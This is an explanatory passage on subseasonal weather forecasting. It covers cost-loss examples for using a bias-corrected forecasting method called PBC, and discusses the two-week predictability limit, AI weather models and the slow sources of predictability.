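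Suppose a water manager can spend \$30,000 to prevent \$100,000 of damage in a very wet week. The ratio of cost to damage is 0.3. If the chance of such a week is 20%, the expected loss is \$20,000, so the manager should wait. If the chance is 35%, the expected loss rises to \$35,000, so the manager should act, which saves \$5,000 on average.

Better forecasts may be worth nothing to this manager until they reach the 30% threshold. Suppose that a reliable forecast marks one week in four as risky, and that very wet weeks occur 20% of the time overall:

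| Chance in risky weeks | Chance in other weeks | Brier skill score | Average saving per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.3% | 0.005 | \$0 |
| 30% | 16.7% | 0.02 | \$0 |
| 35% | 15.0% | 0.05 | \$1,250 |
| 40% | 13.3% | 0.08 | \$2,500 |

The increase from 35% to 40% doubles the saving. A perfect forecast would save \$14,000 a week, and the best forecast in the table saves less than a fifth of that.

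The value of the same forecasts depends on the user's ratio. Someone with a ratio of 0.2 would benefit even from the weakest forecast in the table. Someone with a ratio of 0.05 would protect every week, because the chance never falls that low, and someone with a ratio of 0.6 would never protect, so neither would gain anything from the forecasts. Subseasonal forecasts mostly stay close to climatology, so they help mainly people whose ratio is close to the event's normal frequency.

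For this reason, a weather service should publish the probabilities as well as any warning. A single warning issued at a 30% probability would suit the water manager but would come too late for someone with cheap protection and a lot to lose.

The rule also depends on reliable probabilities. In the invented rainfall example used to explain the algorithm, PBC lowered the chance of a very wet week from 45% to 34.5%. With a ratio of 0.4, a planner following the rule would act on the original forecast but not on the corrected one. If the corrected chance is right, acting would cost \$40,000 to prevent an expected loss of \$34,500. Part of PBC's value could therefore come from preventing unnecessary action.

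Guan and colleagues measured forecast skill, not money saved. Estimating the savings would require real users' costs and losses, along with PBC's probabilities for many past weeks.

### The Texas storms of February 2021

Winn argues that more warning of the Texas storms would have given energy officials time to bring in more trucks of natural gas, but does not report that PBC would have predicted the storms.

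Preparation like this can happen in stages, which lowers the probability needed for the first step. Suppose that reserving trucks costs \$5 million, using them costs another \$25 million, and together these steps prevent \$100 million of losses. Officials reserve the trucks several weeks ahead but use them only if the short-range forecast confirms the cold. If that later forecast is always right, reserving pays when

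$$p \times 100 > 5 + p \times 25 ,$$

which means a chance above about 6.7%. If officials had to pay the full \$30 million at the start, they would need a chance above 30%.

Extreme cold, defined as the coldest 5% of weeks, has a 5% chance in a normal week. With these invented costs, officials would not reserve trucks based on climatology alone, but they would if a forecast doubled the chance to 10%, a realistic shift for a subseasonal forecast. The real threshold would be somewhat higher because short-range forecasts sometimes fail, but counting lives as well as money would lower it.

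Researchers could use the released code to check whether PBC would have given Texas officials a reason to prepare for the freeze of February 2021. That month falls within the nine-year test, and ECMWF's forecast of 28 January covered 15–21 February as its week 3. The check would compare the raw, debiased and corrected probabilities for Texas in that week.

### The Kenyan floods of 2018

In a documented case in Kenya, subseasonal rainfall forecasts provided a useful warning. They show that skilful warnings are possible at this range, but they predate PBC, so they don't show that it would have improved them.

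Other successful forecasts predate PBC. One of the leaders of SubX, a set of US and Canadian models, writes in Scientific American's *Accurate Weather Forecasts 28 Days Out* that it predicted the increased rainfall associated with Hurricane Michael in 2018, the cold outbreak in the Midwest in January 2019 and the Alaskan heatwave of July 2019 several weeks ahead. These are selected successes, so they do not show how often the models gave false alarms.

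Applying the cost-loss rule to floods requires converting the chance of a very wet week into the chance of a flood, because a very wet week does not always cause one. Suppose a town floods in one of every four very wet weeks and at no other time. A 35% chance of a very wet week then means about a 9% chance of a flood, so a measure with a cost-loss ratio of 0.3 would not be worthwhile, even though 35% is above 0.3. Cheaper steps, such as clearing drains or checking emergency supplies, might still be worthwhile.

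To find the right conversion, a service needs local records of rain and floods. It would also have to express the danger level as a percentile for the place and time of year, because PBC works with percentiles. The same 60 mm of rain may be common in the rainy season and very rare a few months later.

### Farming in eastern and southern Africa

Guan and colleagues also say better subseasonal forecasts could help farming in eastern and southern Africa, though it is still only a hope that PBC will do so. A farmer might use a forecast to decide when to plant or whether to buy fertilizer before a possible dry spell.

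The cost-loss rule is based on long-run averages, and a farmer may not have enough seasons for results to approach them. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.3 and a true chance of 35%, acting is correct each time, but the event does not happen in 65% of cases. After ten independent decisions to act, the farmer has about a 26% chance of having spent more than the protection saved. After 50, the chance is about 19%. A family that cannot afford a few wasted payments may reasonably wait for a higher probability than the rule suggests.

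An extension service that advises thousands of farmers is better placed to act on modest probabilities than any one of them, although its results still depend on weather that affects many farms at once. Insurance or shared funds could also help farmers act on such probabilities.

### Energy supply

Energy companies repeatedly have to match supply with demand, and Cohen told Winn that weekly averages are already very useful to the people who do this. Temperature affects demand for heating and cooling, so a buyer could purchase some gas early when the chance of a cold week rises. If storing gas is cheap compared with buying it during a shortage, the cost-loss ratio is low, and a modest shift in probability may be enough to justify buying early.

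The published version of PBC covers only part of what a grid operator needs. Guan and colleagues did not test it on wind or sunshine, which determine much of the renewable power supply. An operator also needs to know whether several regions will be cold at once, and PBC's separate probabilities do not provide this. The method could correct forecasts of wind, or of the average temperature across a whole grid region, if it were trained on those quantities.

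### Use by late 2026

No weather service or company appears to have announced that it uses PBC in its regular forecasts. The press has covered the method, including in a *Forbes* article of 23 October 2026 on the weather for the US midterm elections. MIT News' summary of the article, *A First Look At The U.S. Midterm Election Day Weather Forecast*, says that PBC could extend weather prediction beyond two weeks but names no organisation that relies on it.

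Winn lists co-author Jeremy Berman as working at the data company DTN, while the paper lists Berman at Microsoft. Even if Berman works at DTN, that does not show that DTN uses the method. The documented case closest to operational use is still the AI Weather Quest, in which the team issued real forecasts every week, but no weather service had to base warnings on them.

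## The two-week limit on weather prediction

The limit of about two weeks that textbooks usually give for weather prediction applies to the weather on a particular day. PBC improves forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 without contradicting this limit, because it forecasts probabilities for weekly averages.

### Lorenz's argument

In the simplest kind of chaos, two nearly identical starting states move apart at a steady rate. If the error doubles every $\tau$ days, an initial error $E_0$ grows to its maximum $E_{\max}$, where the forecast is no better than a randomly chosen state, after

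$$T = \tau \log_2\!\left(\frac{E_{\max}}{E_0}\right) .$$

If a forecast error starts at 1/32 of its maximum and doubles every three days, it reaches the maximum in 15 days. Each halving of the initial error adds three days, so better observations could extend the forecast indefinitely.

In 1969, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, argued that the atmosphere is less predictable than this. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the reasoning. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Because motions of different sizes affect each other, the errors spread from the eddies to the clouds and then to the low-pressure system. Even a forecast that started with the large-scale weather exactly right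 would therefore eventually become wrong.

Suppose that forecasters halve the size of the smallest feature they can observe and simulate. The remaining errors are now in smaller features, where they grow faster, so the improvement buys less time than the one before. If each halving adds $r$ times as much as the previous step, the total range is

$$T = T_0\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{T_0}{1-r} .$$

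Palmer uses a first step of seven days and $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives a limit of 14 days. Turbulence theory suggests $r = 2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63, so the total stays below about 2.7 times the first step. With a first step of five days, the limit is about 13.5 days. Halving the size of the smallest features once extends the range to 8.1 days, and halving it ten times, to about a thousandth of the original size, extends it to 13.4 days.

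The ratio comes from the time an eddy takes to turn over. Let $k$ be the wavenumber, which doubles when the size of the eddy halves. In this kind of turbulence, kinetic energy falls with wavenumber as $k^{-5/3}$, so the typical speed of an eddy is proportional to $k^{-1/3}$. The turnover time is size divided by speed:

$$\text{turnover time} \propto \frac{1}{k \cdot k^{-1/3}} = k^{-2/3} .$$

If the energy fell as $k^{-3}$ instead, all eddies would take equally long to turn over. Each halving would then add the same amount of time, so the total would have no limit. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) found this contrast in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*. The $k^{-3}$ pattern fits large weather systems better, so the argument for a finite limit relies on smaller motions.

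Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, question the estimates of this limit. Lorenz had calculated error growth at 21 scales, from 38 metres to 40,000 km, and found a predictability range of 16.8 days for the largest. The meteorologist Douglas Lilly later made the turbulence argument. Shen and colleagues could not reliably recover the ratio $2^{-2/3}$ from Lorenz's results, and they show that whether the sum converges depends on how one divides the motions into scales. The sum therefore explains how a finite limit could arise, but not how long it is.

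### Where the figure of two weeks comes from

The two-week estimate is older than Lorenz's paper. Jule Charney and colleagues made it in a 1966 report, using an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. They put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer, according to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a 2024 review by Shen and others.

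Lorenz later suggested a limit of "perhaps three weeks", according to the review. Lorenz (1975) also pointed out that the theory behind the eventual loss of predictability doesn't specify how fast predictability decays. That rate has to come from models or observations, so the estimated limit can change as they improve.

Most newer estimates are somewhat longer. The table combines results collected by Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, with their own:

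| Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Global model of the 1960s | about 14 days |
| Modern forecasts with a tenth of today's starting error | about 15 days at middle latitudes |
| Nearly identical runs of models detailed enough to simulate thunderstorms | 17 days at middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Ensemble forecasts, which average out random errors | about 23 days |
| AI forecasts with starting states adjusted in hindsight | 27.5 to 33 days |

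These methods define the limit differently. For example, the average of an ensemble can stay skilful after every individual run has lost its skill.

### A 30-day forecast made with hindsight

The last estimate comes from GraphCast, a medium-range AI model. Vonich and Hakim ran it from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They calculated how each value in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting state.

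This reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the forecasts to the following 32 days. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above a common threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days and had detectable skill until day 33.

Real forecasters cannot adjust the starting state to match future weather, so how long a fitted forecast keeps its advantage after the fitting period is a better guide to predictability than the forecast's total length. Forecasts fitted to the first 14 days stayed better than the ordinary ones until about day 30. This is roughly 16 days after the last weather used in the fit, which is close to the conventional two-week limit.

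Part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error on day 4 fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Even so, they interpret their results as a sign that small-scale errors may only weakly affect large-scale weather, which would make the limit longer than Lorenz's argument implies.

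### Why AI models cannot settle the question

AI models may look more predictable than the atmosphere because they leave out the motions in which errors grow fastest. Palmer describes a test that reduced the differences between starting states to a thousandth of their usual size. The differences then grew rapidly in a physics-based model, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

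Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced this difference to the training data. They trained AI models on a simplified system with eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Models trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth. Models trained on only the slow variables at every tenth step did not reproduce it, but their errors in forecasting those variables were about one-seventh as large.

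Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps gave them for 2.0 days, and its errors grew more like those of a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI models learn the average effect of small, fast motions without their rapid error growth. This helps forecasts, but a long predictable range in an AI model therefore does not prove that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

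Running stably for months doesn't prove that a model can predict the weather beyond two weeks. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year. Some became unstable, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable ones produced different weather from different starting states, but a forecast can depend on its starting state and still be wrong.

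The missing small-scale error growth may matter less for today's forecasts, because errors in the large-scale starting state are still substantial. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that such errors dominated ensemble forecasts of two winter storms. They suggest that these errors, as well as those spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts of weather over tens to hundreds of kilometres.

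### What the limit leaves open

Forecasters can sometimes tell four weeks ahead that a week is likely to be wetter than usual, even if they cannot tell whether it will rain on a given day. This is possible when slowly changing conditions make some kinds of weather more likely than others.

Suppose a slow influence, such as ocean temperature, typically shifts the expected temperature by 1 °C either way, while unpredictable weather moves daily temperatures by about 5 °C. If a week contains the equivalent of two independent days, averaging over the week reduces the unpredictable part to about 3.5 °C. When the slow influence adds 1 °C, the chance of a temperature in the warmest fifth rises from 20% to about 26% for a single day and 28% for the weekly average. The forecaster can know this without knowing the weather on any day of the week.

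### The slower sources of predictability

The Madden–Julian oscillation is one of the main sources of predictability at this range. Its belt of rain usually takes 30 to 60 days to circle the tropics. The rain releases heat high in the atmosphere, which sets off waves that travel towards the poles and can shift storm tracks over the North Pacific and North America. A forecaster who knows where the rain belt is now can estimate where it will be in two or three weeks and which regions it is likely to affect. In tests by Peings and colleagues, AI models reproduced these distant effects realistically.

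Sudden stratospheric warmings can influence winter weather for even longer. Strong westerly winds normally circle the Arctic in the winter stratosphere. During a sudden warming they weaken or reverse, and the disturbance can spread downward over the following weeks. This often raises the chance of cold weather in northern Europe and Asia, and sometimes in the eastern United States. ECMWF reports that 45 members of its AI ensemble predicted the warming of 10 November 2026 seventeen days ahead. This is one selected success, but it shows that models can sometimes predict a large stratospheric event more than two weeks ahead.

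The ocean changes slowly because water stores a lot of heat. During El Niño, unusually warm water in the tropical Pacific shifts the main areas of tropical rain for months, which affects weather far away. Lorenz later cited El Niño when he argued that some aspects of weather are predictable more than a month ahead.

Soil moisture has a more local effect. Wet ground uses some of the sun's energy to evaporate water, while dry ground passes more of that energy to the air as heat. Unusually dry soil can therefore raise the chance of a hot summer week, until rain wets the ground again.

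### The "predictability desert"

Meteorologists have called the subseasonal range a "predictability desert" because it lies between two more predictable ranges. In its announcement of AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF explains that most of the information from the starting state is gone after about two weeks, while the influence of the ocean and land is still weak.

Guan and colleagues put more emphasis on the models, attributing the predictability desert to errors that accumulate during the forecast and to complex links between the atmosphere, land, ocean and sea ice, which change at different speeds. A correction can reduce the forecast errors that a model introduces, but it cannot strengthen the ocean's influence or prolong that of the starting state.

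Some periods are easier to predict two to six weeks ahead than others. Palmer notes that predictability varies with the state of the atmosphere, and that ensemble members stay closer together when that state is more predictable. The PBC team calls such periods "windows of opportunity" and looked for them in its earlier work on adaptive bias correction.

### Cohen's view and ECMWF's view

Judah Cohen told Winn that the two-week limit "may have held people back" from studying longer forecasts, and that he never fully believed it. He thinks that the atmosphere could in theory produce infinitely many patterns but keeps returning to a few, and that once one of these occurs, a forecaster can predict the next.

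It is hard to test whether the limit discouraged research. Cohen describes the limit as Lorenz's claim that nobody can predict weather beyond two weeks, but Lorenz was less strict in his own writings.

Favoured patterns do make the future easier to predict, but only if the order or duration of the patterns is predictable too. Suppose that a region alternates between a cold pattern and a mild one, each equally common, and that the current pattern has a 70% chance of continuing from one week to the next. The chance of having the same pattern $n$ weeks later is

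$$P_n = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4^n .$$

After three weeks, the probability is 53%, barely better than a coin toss. If the pattern had a 90% chance of continuing each week, it would be 76%. The uncertainty builds up because each week's outcome is uncertain and depends on the week before.

Cohen's view and ECMWF's can therefore both be right. Most of the information in the starting state can disappear within two weeks while a few slow patterns, such as a disturbed stratosphere, last longer. Cohen and ECMWF differ mainly in how much useful information they expect from those patterns.

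### Whether PBC overcomes chaos

PBC corrects probabilities and does not simulate the atmosphere, so the ensemble members still drift apart as quickly as before. Guan and colleagues similarly write that PBC "targets predictable errors rather than attempting to relearn full atmospheric dynamics".

Removing a repeated error lets forecasters use a signal that the model had already captured, but it does not add a new one. The two weeks of observations in Persistence++, however, can add information that the model handles badly. When Guan and colleagues corrected PoET's forecasts, Persistence++ did better than Debias++ for precipitation, which they attribute to its use of recent observations. Last week's rain may help by providing clues about soil moisture or slow tropical weather patterns. But Persistence++ also changes the weight on the model's forecast, so the comparison does not isolate the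 effect of the observations. Refitting Persistence++ without the two observed weeks would show how much they contribute.

Models lose some signal that is still present in the atmosphere. In a forecast started on 19 January 2010, ECMWF's physics-based model weakened the Madden–Julian oscillation too quickly, while AIFS-SUBS followed its observed path more closely. PBC can probably recover only part of the lost signal, because it corrects each place separately and does not use the position of the tropical rain belt as an input.

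PBC's results show that existing subseasonal forecasts contained more usable information than their scores suggested. They cannot show that the limit for daily weather has been extended, because that would require forecasts for individual days that stay accurate for longer than existing ones, and PBC does not forecast individual days.

### How much signal may remain

PBC's scores give a rough idea of how much of the weather's variation can already be predicted. If weekly temperatures follow a bell curve and the forecasts are reliable, PBC's temperature scores correspond to predicting about 16–21% of the variation from week to week, part of which may come from the warming trend. The other 80% or so is a mixture of weather that cannot be predicted and signal that forecasters have not yet found, and the scores don't show how much of it is each.

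Researchers could estimate the missing signal with a "perfect-model" test:

1. Choose one ensemble member and treat it as the real weather.
2. Use the other members to forecast it.
3. Repeat this for every member and many start dates, and average the scores.

If this test gave an RPSS of 0.15 and the best real forecasts scored 0.12, the difference of 0.03 would estimate the skill still lost to errors. But the test measures how predictable the model's weather is, and the real atmosphere may be more or less predictable. The estimate would be too low if the model's Madden–Julian oscillation faded too quickly, and too high if its weather were too persistent. Running the test with several models would at least show how much the estimates differ.

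Another approach is to find past dates with very similar weather and measure how quickly the weather diverged afterwards. Lorenz tried this in 1969, but the historical record was too short to contain close matches. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from such matches would require about $10^{30}$ years of data.

Better forecasts offer more direct evidence, because a new method that outperforms PBC on data used to fit neither must be using predictable signal that PBC missed. Failure to outperform PBC would be weaker evidence that no signal remains, especially if both methods start from the same ECMWF ensemble and share its errors. Researchers could add the phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation, stratospheric winds or soil moisture to PBC's regression one at a time, and test each version on years not used to fit it.

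The short record limits this approach too, because estimating the weight of each extra input lowers the expected RPSS by about 0.001. An input that improves the score by less than this would make the forecasts worse on average, even if it does influence the weather. This kind of method may therefore be unable to use some of the remaining signal until forecasters have longer records or better models.
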